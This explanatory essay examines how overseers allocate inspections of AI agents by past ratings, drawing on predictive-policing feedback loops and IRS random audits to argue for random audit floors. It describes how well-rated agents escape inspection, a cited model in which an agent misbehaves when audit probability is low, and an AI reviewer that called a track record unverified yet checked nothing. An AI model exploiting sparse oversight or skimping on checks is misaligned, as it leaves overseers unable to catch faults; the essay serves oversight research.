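# Allocating oversight across AI agents by past ratings while keeping the ratings correctable

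## Why a good rating can outlive the evidence for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running code, searching databases or sending messages, choosing each step based on the last. Organisations that use agents remain answerable for the results, so somebody has to check the work. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system, and can rarely check everything. Allocating oversight means deciding which pieces of work get an *inspection*, a check thorough enough to have some chance of revealing whether the work was faulty. Tax offices, customs services and factories have long faced the same decision.

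Agents have made time for checking scarcer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI, the share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the median reviewer still did about three reviews with comments a month. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers read only 33 of the 86 papers that the research system ScientistTwo produced. AI review tools do some of the reviewing, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using them removes the difficulty of handling the volume of reviews.

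An overseer uses past inspections to give each agent a *rating*, which is the overseer's current estimate of how likely the agent is to fail. Inspecting an agent that fails one task in ten finds, on average, five times as many faults as inspecting one that fails one in fifty, so it is reasonable to direct inspections to agents with bad ratings. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends a similar approach for research, with lighter oversight for agents that people have verified extensively in a field and heavier oversight for new uses. Sometimes it is best not to check at all. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) modelled a worker who checks AI drafts. In one example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600, so checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. But the overseer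 learns an agent's failure rate only through inspections, and the rating determines how many inspections the agent gets.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose that agents A and B both fail 4% of their tasks, but the overseer does not know this. The overseer can make 50 inspections a month and in January makes 25 of each agent. The inspections of A find no failures, which happens with probability 0.96^25, or about 36%. The inspections of B find two, so its estimated failure rate is 8%. From February, the overseer uses all 50 inspections on B.

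By the end of the year, B has had 575 inspections and, on average, 24 failures. Its estimated failure rate is 4.2%, close to the truth. A's estimate is still zero out of 25 and will be the same in ten years. However well B behaves, the inspections will never return to A, because B's two January failures stay on the record and keep its estimate above zero.

None of this takes unusual luck. When two agents both fail 4% of the time, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them has a clean record in January. Even an agent that fails 10% of its tasks has a 7% chance of passing 25 inspections. The overseer also doesn't find out if A gets worse later, say after a software update. Such *drift*, a change over time in how often or in what way an agent fails, makes the old rating out of date without changing it. *Self-confirming trust* is a good rating that persists because it reduces the inspections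 that could show it to be wrong.

The trouble arises partly because the overseer read too much into a short record. After k clean inspections, the overseer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k), a standard bound that Lijo applies to AI drafts. For 25 clean inspections, the bound is about 11%. A worker would need 352 checked drafts, all clean, to certify the 0.85% rate at which checking stops being worthwhile in the example above.

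An overseer could rank agents by this upper bound instead of by the best guess. A's bound would stay at 11% while B's fell. After two more months, B would typically have six failures in 125 inspections, which gives a bound of about 9%, and inspections would go back to A. So the trap comes from rules that ignore how little evidence a rating rests on, as many simple rules do.

### Which mistakes correct themselves

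In January, the overseer rated B too low and A too high. The low rating led the overseer to inspect B, and those inspections corrected the mistake, but the overseer stopped inspecting A because of its high rating, so there were no inspections to correct that one.

Suppose every agent in a large fleet fails 4% of its tasks, and an overseer stops inspecting any agent that has a clean first month. About 36% of the agents permanently keep an estimated failure rate of zero. The estimates for the rest settle at 4%, so the average estimate is about 2.6%. This makes the fleet look over a third safer than it is, even though every inspection result was accurate.

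*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes the mechanism in general terms, for procedures that sample more from whichever option has the higher average so far. If an option's early results are too high by chance, it is sampled more and its average falls back towards the true value, but if they are too low, it is sampled less and its average stays too low. An overseer looking for faults samples more from agents with high failure rates, so the estimates that stay too low are estimates of failure. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the bias can turn positive when the analyst also picks a favourable moment to stop or a favourable option to report. An overseer who publishes only the figure for the worst-looking agent may well overstate that agent's failures.

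Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the "hot stove effect", a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and never learns that the meal was an exception, whereas someone who overrates a restaurant keeps going back until they know better. Undue pessimism therefore survives. In oversight the bias runs the other way, because overseers neglect the agents they think are good, so undue optimism survives. In both cases, the surviving error leads people away from the evidence against it.

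Reducing inspections instead of ending them does not remove the bias. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that it remains when a learner takes fewer samples of the option that looks inferior. Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor. An overseer who responds slowly to records will keep some inspections on A, but will also be slow to move inspections towards an agent that has gone badly wrong.

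In machine learning, this problem is called *selective labels*: outcomes are observed only for the cases an earlier decision selected. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Medicine has an older, related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy go wrong when doctors establish the true disease status of only selected patients. Bail resembles the hot stove, because detention prevents the court from getting the evidence that would correct undue suspicion. With inspection, undue trust lasts instead, because an overseer who trusts an agent inspects it less and so gets less evidence about it. The closest formal match to an overseer who works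 from ratings is the setting of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), where the model's score determines which outcomes are observed.

An overseer's suspicion of an agent corrects itself only if the overseer divides the number of faults found by the number of inspections made. If the overseer uses raw counts, suspicion can keep growing, because inspecting an agent more often turns up more faults, which prompt still more inspections. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved that this can happen with police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

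The term "self-confirming" comes from game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines such an equilibrium as one in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Players may still be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently, because they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs. For example, a government may wrongly believe that low inflation would bring high unemployment. It therefore keeps inflation high and never collects the data that would refute the belief.

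In *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (2009), the same two economists, Fudenberg and Levine, later asked when people escape a false belief. They argued that a false belief can last indefinitely if it keeps people from trying a policy, whereas one that leads them to try a bad policy gets corrected when the policy visibly fails. They simulated a learner with a familiar option worth zero and an untried option that was better than it looked. When the learner valued the next period half as much as the present one, it never tried the second option. When it valued the next period 90% as much and had only a mild prejudice against the untried option, it spent about half of the (discounted) time on the better choice. A stronger prejudice prevented the trial even at 90%. By analogy, an overseer who cares only about this month's catches has no reason to inspect A, but one who cares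 about next year's may have a reason, unless A's rating is already very good.

Undue trust also does more harm than undue suspicion while it lasts. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the failure rate is a tenth of its true value loses almost five times as many minutes, counting the damage from escaped faults, as one who thinks it is ten times the true value. Lijo also tested the effect of a false good record on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up any of nine figures in a draft financial brief. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer this true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo gave it a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, each time because it had not looked at a line that would have exposed the error. Adding an instruction to treat the track record as unverified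 barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo tested only one model, planted the errors and wrote a penalty for checking into the prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other reviewers.

### Counting rarely inspected work in full

Unequal inspection also distorts the estimated failure rate for the whole fleet, though this distortion can be corrected. Suppose trusted agents complete 1,000 tasks in a month, and the overseer inspects 20 of them at random and finds one failure. Distrusted agents complete 100 tasks, and the overseer inspects all of them and finds ten failures. Pooling the inspections gives 11 failures in 120, or 9.2%. This overstates the fleet's failure rate because the distrusted agents did a small part of the work but received most of the inspections.

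*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each inspected case as 1 divided by its *inspection probability*, the chance that the allocation rule would pick it. For the trusted agents that chance was 20 in 1,000, or 2%, so their one failure counts as 50. The distrusted agents' 10 failures count as one each. The estimated total is 60 failures in 1,100 tasks, about 5.5%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a task with a 2% chance of inspection enters the sum one time in fifty, with a weight of fifty. Although 10 of the 11 failures the overseer saw came from distrusted agents, by this estimate trusted agents produced 50 of the 60 failures that occurred.

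The weighted estimate is unstable, however. It would have been 0.9% if the 20 inspections of trusted work had found no failures, and 10% if they had found two. If an agent's inspection probability is zero, its weight is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. None of that agent's failures can then enter the sum, and the overseer can only guess at them from other agents or older records.

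A *random audit floor*, a minimum inspection probability that applies to every agent whatever its rating, keeps the weights finite. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) describe a method that audits every AI decision whose confidence score is below a moving threshold and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability, which serves as the floor. Each error found, weighted by the inverse of its audit probability, moves the threshold. They prove that the share of errors escaping audit differs from the chosen target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the size of the threshold's steps, γ the spot-check probability and n the expected number of errors. With 1,000 expected errors, a spot-check rate of 2% adds five percentage points to that margin, while a rate of 0.1% adds a hundred, which leaves no guarantee. The proof needs no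 assumption about how good the confidence scores are, but it does assume that the auditor recognises every error.

### Finding faults, estimating them and deterring them

Whether a floor is worthwhile depends on what the inspections are for. If the aim is to find and fix faults, each inspection should go where a fault is most likely. In the example above, moving ten inspections from distrusted to trusted agents would find half a fault fewer on average, because distrusted agents fail about 10% of the time and trusted agents about 5%. If the aim is to estimate how common faults are, every agent needs a known inspection probability above zero, even if it is probably fine. The United States Internal Revenue Service runs separate audits for the two aims, and *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studied whether one programme could serve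 both. How soon a floor exposes a single bad agent depends on the size of the fleet and the budget.

Inspections can also deter misbehaviour. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI models in training. In the paper's model, an agent does better by behaving well when the audit probability times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from misbehaving. If the gain is 1 and the loss 20, the audit probability has to be above 5%. Deterring a well-rated agent therefore depends on its chance of being inspected, and allocating inspections by ratings alone pushes that chance towards zero.

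Harsher penalties are an imperfect substitute for inspections because, as misconduct becomes rarer, an auditor rewarded for catching it has less reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues find that good behaviour with no auditing is not a stable outcome in their game so long as misbehaving brings any gain, so they adjust both sides' rewards during training. They use "incentive" narrowly, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. In that sense, inspections deter an agent whose training has ended only if their results feed into its next round of training.

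## Predictive policing in Oakland: patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. A patrol works much like an inspection. Officers notice some of the offences in the places they visit, and these go into the records the software uses for its next forecast. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty American cities used PredPol, the best-known product, by 2015.

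PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and gives each box a score before every shift:

μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past recorded crimes in the box, θ is the average number of further crimes that each one triggers, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. Patrols go to the boxes with the highest scores. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that the formula suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake enters the data wherever it happens. Police are in only some places at any time, and the formula has no term for how often they were in a box to notice a crime.

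Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. To estimate drug use independently of the police, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across the city, yet police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. They ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, and it mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

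This first run contained no feedback, because the algorithm used only Oakland's actual police records. For a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts then placed a growing share of the city's crime in the targeted areas. But the 20% was an assumption, and later field evidence suggests it holds for some kinds of crime and not for others.

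Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, and does not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that the feedback loop would make even initially representative records unrepresentative. All the Oakland results come from simulations because the city never tried the software. Its police dropped a planned $150,000 purchase in December 2016, according to Oakland Privacy's *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017).

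### An urn of recorded incidents

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A, or λ_B in district B.
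3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is both the police force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues ask whether each district ends up with patrols in proportion to its crime.

If both districts have the same crime rate, patrols should be split equally, but the urn has no tendency to move towards an equal split. When 70% of the balls are red, A gets 70% of the patrols and produces 70% of the new incidents, so on average its share stays at 70%. In the long run, A's share settles at a value drawn at random from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for each district at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, A's final share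 will almost always be between 58% and 65%, close to the 62% in the starting records. A longer starting record therefore makes the final share less random, but it also preserves any error in that record.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts evenly split. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 500 in A find 50 crimes and the 500 in B find 55. A's share of the new balls is 47.6%, which would be its correct share of patrols. But the new balls lower A's share of the urn below 50%, so A gets fewer patrols and an even smaller share of the next batch of balls. A's share of the urn keeps falling because, at every split, its share of the new balls is smaller than its share of the urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B.

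With such similar rates, however, the shift toward B is extremely slow. A's balls grow roughly as the 10/11th power of B's. If each district starts with 100 balls, it takes about three million patrols for B's share to reach two thirds. When districts or agents differ only slightly, lasting effects of the starting records are a more likely problem for an overseer than one district or agent getting all the attention.

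Forgetting old records makes patrols concentrate in one district faster. PredPol learns from a limited window of past data, and Ensign and colleagues simulated this in their Oakland runs by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The urn then stays small, so each new incident has more influence. A district can also lose its last ball, after which no patrol ever returns.

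The Oakland runs used Lum and Isaac's data for the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents and for a third district chosen at random. The starting counts were 609, 379 and 7. The estimated numbers of drug incidents per day were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The top district should therefore have received 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the random one. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share went to 100% in both pairings. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's own algorithm 300 times, each for a simulated year. The shares varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct values.

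Police find the most crimes by sending every patrol to the district with the higher crime rate, but their records then make it look as if all crime happens there, even if the other district later has the higher rate.

### Correcting the record

Ensign and colleagues' repair adds a step between finding a crime and recording it. The officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the second ball is red 90% of the time, so the officer discards 90% of the crimes found in A but only 10% of those found in B.

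If 100 patrols are split 90 to 10 between districts A and B, and the crime rate is 10% in both, the patrols in A find nine crimes on average and those in B find one. An average of 0.9 crimes then go on record in each district. The urn now gains equal numbers of new balls for A and B, however lopsided it is, and gradually returns to the right split. In general, if p is A's share of the patrols, A gains p·λ_A·(1 − p) balls a day on average and B gains (1 − p)·λ_B·p. Both share the factor p(1 − p), so the new balls arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B.

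The repair is a form of inverse-probability weighting that uses a lottery to decide which crimes to keep. Ordinary weighting would keep all ten crimes, counting each one in A as 1/0.9 and each one in B as 1/0.1, for a total of ten in each district. The lottery keeps each crime in A with a 10% chance and each one in B with a 90% chance, the same one-to-nine ratio as the weights. Because the lottery changes only the data going into the software, a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. With the repair, the urn converged on the correct shares in the Oakland runs, and PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around them.

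The lottery wastes information, though. In the example, fewer than two of every ten discovered crimes end up on record, on average. If 99% of the patrols were in A, the average would be 0.2. If all of them were in A, the record would stop changing, because neither the lottery nor weighting can supply data from a district where nobody goes.

Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend to more than two districts, but the second draw would have to change. Suppose three districts have equal crime and get 80%, 10% and 10% of the patrols. Discarding incidents when the colours match would keep 20%, 90% and 90% of them, and the first district would still supply 47% of the new records. Dividing each district's incidents by its patrol share would give each the correct third. An overseer of many agents would therefore do better to divide each agent's recorded incidents by its share of the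 oversight.

### Counts and rates

The urn model produces runaway feedback because it counts the crimes found and ignores how many patrols it took to find them. The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose two agents both fail 10% of their tasks, and an overseer inspects 90 tasks by the first and ten by the second. The inspections find nine faults in the first agent's work and one in the second's. If the rating is the number of faults found, as it might be on a dashboard that lists incidents per agent, the first agent looks nine times as bad and keeps getting nine times as many inspections. If the overseer divides faults by inspections, both agents come out at 10%, and there is no reason to keep inspecting the first more often.

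A rating based on fault counts therefore directs more and more oversight to the agents that the overseer already watches. A rating based on faults per inspection avoids this feedback, but it becomes outdated for agents that the overseer stops watching. An overseer who has kept a log of inspections can convert counts into rates without any further inspections. Updating an outdated rate, however, requires new inspections. Tax authorities, for example, get these by selecting some audits at random.

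A follow-up paper, *Decision Making with Limited Feedback* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018), treats predictive policing as a problem of this second kind. It uses partial monitoring, a framework in which a learner's choices determine what it observes. It gives the first algorithms for the problem with a proven bound on *regret*, the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

### Evidence that arrives without a patrol

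Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn. Both districts now gain balls every day, and the one with the patrol gains extra balls for crimes the officer finds. Neither district can disappear from the record, so one district's share of patrols no longer climbs to 100%. But discovered crimes still depend on where the patrols go, which gives the district with more crime too large a share. The table shows the top Oakland district's share of patrols. The figures that include residents' reports come from Ensign and colleagues' formula, with equal weight on reported and discovered crimes.

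| Top district paired with | Share of starting records | Correct share | Discovered crimes only | With residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second district | 61.6% | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Random district | 98.9% | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Giving reports even a little weight brings the formula's allocation much closer to the correct one. For the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B should get 52.4% of the patrols. The formula gives it 100% when there are no reports, 62% when reports have a tenth of the weight, and 53.6% when they have half. In simulations, however, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. To correct mixed records, Ensign and colleagues discard only crimes that officers discovered, since the reports do not depend on patrols.

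For AI agents, user complaints and downstream failures serve the same purpose as residents' reports. For example, a customer might dispute a refund, or a program might crash after a coding agent changes it. This evidence can reach the overseer even if nobody inspects the agent. However, the urn model assumes that people report crimes at the true rate everywhere, which they don't do in practice.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, based a simulation on a survey in Bogotá, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone and had it pick the 50 square kilometres where it expected the most crime each day. Usaquén had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, and the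 model predicted only 20.4% of its true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1%. An area in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. Patrols did not affect the data in the simulation, so uneven reporting was enough to cause these errors.

Akpinar and colleagues then divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate. The number of predicted hot spots per district came closer to the truth, but they were often in the wrong places within a district. Complaints about AI agents probably have similar gaps. Customers soon notice when a support agent gives them a wrong answer, but an agent that tidies an internal database can make errors for months before anyone complains. An overseer who knows roughly what share of each agent's faults leads to complaints can correct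 the agent's total, but can't tell from that share which tasks the unreported faults occurred in.

### Arrests and crimes in the field

Independent field studies are scarce, partly because vendors have not released their raw data, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. The main experiment ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm of the type PredPol uses or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

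Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in racial make-up between the people arrested in the algorithm's boxes and those arrested in the analysts' boxes. Police made many more arrests in the algorithm's boxes: 61 against 33 in one division, 57 against 34 in another, and 208 against 102 in the third. But the algorithm had also picked places with two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime were 8.5% in the algorithm's boxes against 14.9% in the analysts' boxes in the first division, 5.6% against 7.0% in the second, and 10.7% against 10.3% in the third. Only the difference in the first division was statistically significant.

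The trial shows how counts and rates can give different impressions, but it did not test the feedback loop. The forecasts used reported burglaries and car thefts, so an extra arrest could not raise a box's score the next day. The rates were also per reported crime, not per hour of patrol, so they do not show what each visit produced. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and that the outcome might be worse if forecasts relied on arrests or on offences where police have more discretion. Akpinar and colleagues note that the trial's researchers were affiliated with PredPol.

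Jabri's study comes closer to testing the loop. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes behind its PredPol forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received with similar ones they did not. Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%, with no sign that the crime moved to neighboring areas. There was weak evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri had no data on where patrols went, so these are the effects of flagging a box.

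Whether patrols raise or lower the count therefore depends on what goes into the records. Burglary victims usually report the crime themselves, so if patrols deter burglars, the records shrink and the patrols move on. Traffic offences mostly enter the records when an officer sees them, so patrols add to the count. The urn model covers only the second case. With AI agents, a count of faults would tend to fall under close inspection if each finding led to a fix that prevented similar faults. It would tend to grow if inspectors mostly recorded things that nobody else would notice, such as untidy code.

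### Where the urn is too simple

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols across Baltimore's neighbourhoods. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends patrols wherever recorded crimes are densest. They ran the comparison in eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

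Under PredPol, patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with hot-spot policing based on the last month's records, and in three when it used a longer history. So the feedback is not limited to predictive software, and a longer history seems to slow it, which fits the urn model, where forgetting speeds it up. But PredPol also detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. The bias grows steadily in the urn model, but here it sometimes shrank for a while when the pattern of crime changed. PredPol's patrols drifted mostly towards White neighbourhoods when the simulation used all crimes, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only assaults. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and left out deterrence, which Jabri found to be substantial.

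The urn model is also less extreme than real systems in that it gives every district with at least one ball some chance of a patrol. Real systems usually take a fixed number of boxes from the top of the list. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each police district got the extra patrols, so the box in 25th place had no chance of one that shift. Similarly, if an overseer always inspects the ten agents with the worst ratings, the eleventh has no chance of being inspected.

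The urn model assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate in whichever district they visit. Ensign and colleagues concede that their repair may fail without this assumption, and Semsar and colleagues point out that officers tend to be more vigilant in areas the software has flagged. Reviewers of AI agents may behave similarly, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when it checked less after being given a low error rate. Suppose two agents both fail 10% of their tasks, but reviewers recognise 90% of the distrusted agent's faults and only 50% of the trusted agent's. Reviewers will then find faults in 9% and 5% of inspections, which seems to confirm both ratings even though the overseer has correctly divided the faults found by the number of inspections. The overseer can prevent this by hiding from reviewers which agent did the work, and can measure it by planting known faults in both agents' work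 and counting how many the reviewers catch.

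## United States tax audits: a random sample beside the targeted one

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives more than 140 million individual tax returns a year and can audit only a small share of them. It directs most audits to returns it rates as likely to contain errors. Since the 1960s it has also audited some returns at random, apart from a gap of more than a decade. The random audits show the IRS when its ratings are wrong, and the gap gives some idea of what happens to ratings without random audits.

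### Two kinds of audit

The IRS runs operational audits to collect unpaid tax. It chooses returns for these audits using the Discriminant Function (DIF), a set of formulas that predict from the entries on a return how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. In 1992 the IRS chose over 55% of its audits of individuals by DIF score, according to *Tax Administration* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

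The IRS uses research audits to measure how much tax goes unpaid. It runs them through the National Research Program (NRP), which sampled about 15,000 returns a year when Henderson and colleagues studied it. The IRS sorts returns into groups by income and type, draws a random sample from each group, and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Auditors check a return almost line by line in a research audit, but only specific issues in an operational audit.

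The IRS uses the research audits, rather than the operational audits, to estimate how much tax individuals underreport and to build the DIF formulas. This separation prevents the kind of feedback that Ensign and colleagues found with police patrols. Suppose the formulas wrongly rate restaurant owners as honest. Operational audits will rarely select them, but research audits will include them as often as before. If the research audits find unpaid tax, the next version of the formulas will give restaurant owners higher scores.

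The research sample sets a minimum rate of random audits, though a very low one. For 2014, the IRS made research audits of 14,357 out of 143 million returns, or about one in 10,000. These audits are still useful because DIF rates types of return rather than people, so an audit of one restaurant owner provides evidence about the others. Inspecting one AI agent can likewise provide evidence about others if they run the same model with similar instructions. If the agents differ, a clean result for one provides little evidence about another, so each needs its own inspections.

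### The years without random audits

Before the NRP, the IRS ran the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), which supplied data for new individual DIF formulas every three years until 1988. Its last round, for 1988, covered about 50,000 individual returns. The formulas made audits much more productive. Before the IRS introduced them in 1969, auditors chose returns largely by judgement, and 46% of audits ended with no change to the tax owed. By 1992, that share had fallen to about 15%.

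The IRS planned a much larger round for 1994, covering more than 150,000 returns, including those of small companies and partnerships. Taxpayers, members of Congress and the press objected that honest people would have to produce records for every line of their returns. The IRS was also short of money. It postponed the round indefinitely on 23 October 1995 and never carried it out. Charles Bennett notes in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* that the IRS relied on the 1988 data for 14 years.

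As the data aged, the no-change rate, meaning the share of audits that found nothing to change, rose. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports a rate of 19% for returns filed in 1994 and 24% for 1998 returns. The IRS expected 27% for returns filed in 2005.

Drift is a likely cause, since tax law and taxpayers' behaviour both changed after 1988. But the mix of audits also changed, for example during a campaign in 1993 and 1994 against people who had not filed returns, and the figures do not separate the two effects. The 24% rate was still about half the rate without the formulas, so the old score had lost some of its value but remained useful.

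The no-change rate also reflects only one kind of mistake. It rises when auditors visit more honest taxpayers, but dishonest taxpayers with good scores do not affect it, because auditors rarely visit them. If a new method of evasion had spread in the 1990s among returns that scored as safe, the no-change rate could have stayed the same. An overseer of AI agents who tracks only how often targeted inspections find faults can likewise miss faults in agents with good ratings.

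The IRS's last random audits of partnerships covered returns filed in 1982. By 1996, it had stopped using DIF scores for partnerships because it considered the data from those audits too old.

Random audits resumed with returns for 2001. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the first NRP sample at about 45,000 returns. From 2006, the IRS took a smaller sample every year instead of a large one every few years. Each annual sample usually had between 12,500 and 14,200 returns, and the IRS combined three years of results for each estimate.

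### The burden on honest taxpayers

Critics were right that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the research audits of 2006, about 55% of returns needed no change. Henderson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may comply less after an audit that finds nothing.

However, a stale score also leads to audits of honest taxpayers, as GAO pointed out in 1996. A round of 50,000 random audits every three years averages about 16,700 a year. If 55% result in no change, about 9,200 of those are audits of honest taxpayers. If the IRS chooses about 180,000 audits a year by score, a rise in the no-change rate from 19% to 24% adds about as many. The IRS was making hundreds of thousands of enforcement audits a year at the time, so the two burdens were probably of similar size. But a line-by-line random audit is more demanding than an ordinary one, and this rough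 calculation does not justify a round three times as large.

GAO suggested ways to cut the 1994 sample by up to 119,000 returns. One was to leave out returns that looked compliant to IRS auditors. This would have spared many honest people an audit, but the returns with the best ratings would have had no chance of being inspected. Random audits are most useful for finding noncompliant returns that look compliant.

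The designers of the National Research Program (NRP) found a better compromise. Under the plan GAO described in 2002, examiners would first check 49,000 returns against records the IRS could already obtain, such as reports from employers and banks. The IRS expected to accept about 8,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer and to settle another 9,000 by mail. Most of the remaining audits would cover only the lines that examiners could not verify in other ways. The IRS also planned full line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns in the sample to measure and correct any bias from the lighter checks.

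An overseer of AI agents could similarly run automated tests on a random sample of tasks and have a person thoroughly inspect a small random part of that sample to estimate what the tests miss. The fairness objection is weaker for AI agents because no innocent person has to search for old receipts, though inspecting a careful agent still delays its work and takes up a reviewer's time.

### Testing whether one set of audits can do both jobs

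Running two programmes is expensive because research audits recover little money and operational audits add nothing to the estimates. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could replace both.

The researchers used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated the audited returns as if they were the whole population. Because the IRS had already audited all of these returns, they could look up what any selection rule would have found and missed. Each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived after a one-year delay, so the choices for 2008 used only results from 2006. All audits in the first two years were random. The researchers ran every rule on 20 datasets, each with a different 80% of the returns.

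The rules used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used 500 entries on a return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. *Greedy* selection audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions. It estimates the average unpaid tax by averaging the model's predictions over all returns, including those it did not audit.

*Epsilon-greedy* selection picks a return at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the remaining return with the highest prediction. With ε at 0.1, about 60 of the 600 audits are random. The method can estimate the average from the model's predictions, as greedy selection does, or from the random audits alone.

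Henderson and colleagues' own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, works as follows, with the settings they used for their best-paying version:

1. Audit the 480 returns with the highest predictions, which uses 80% of the budget.
2. Rescale the predictions to run from 0 to 1 and convert each prediction r into e^(αr), with α = 5. A higher α gives more weight to risky returns.
3. Sort the remaining returns into bins with similar values.
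4. Give each bin a chance of selection in proportion to its average value, but never below a set minimum.
5. Make the last 120 picks by drawing a bin according to these chances and then a return at random from that bin.

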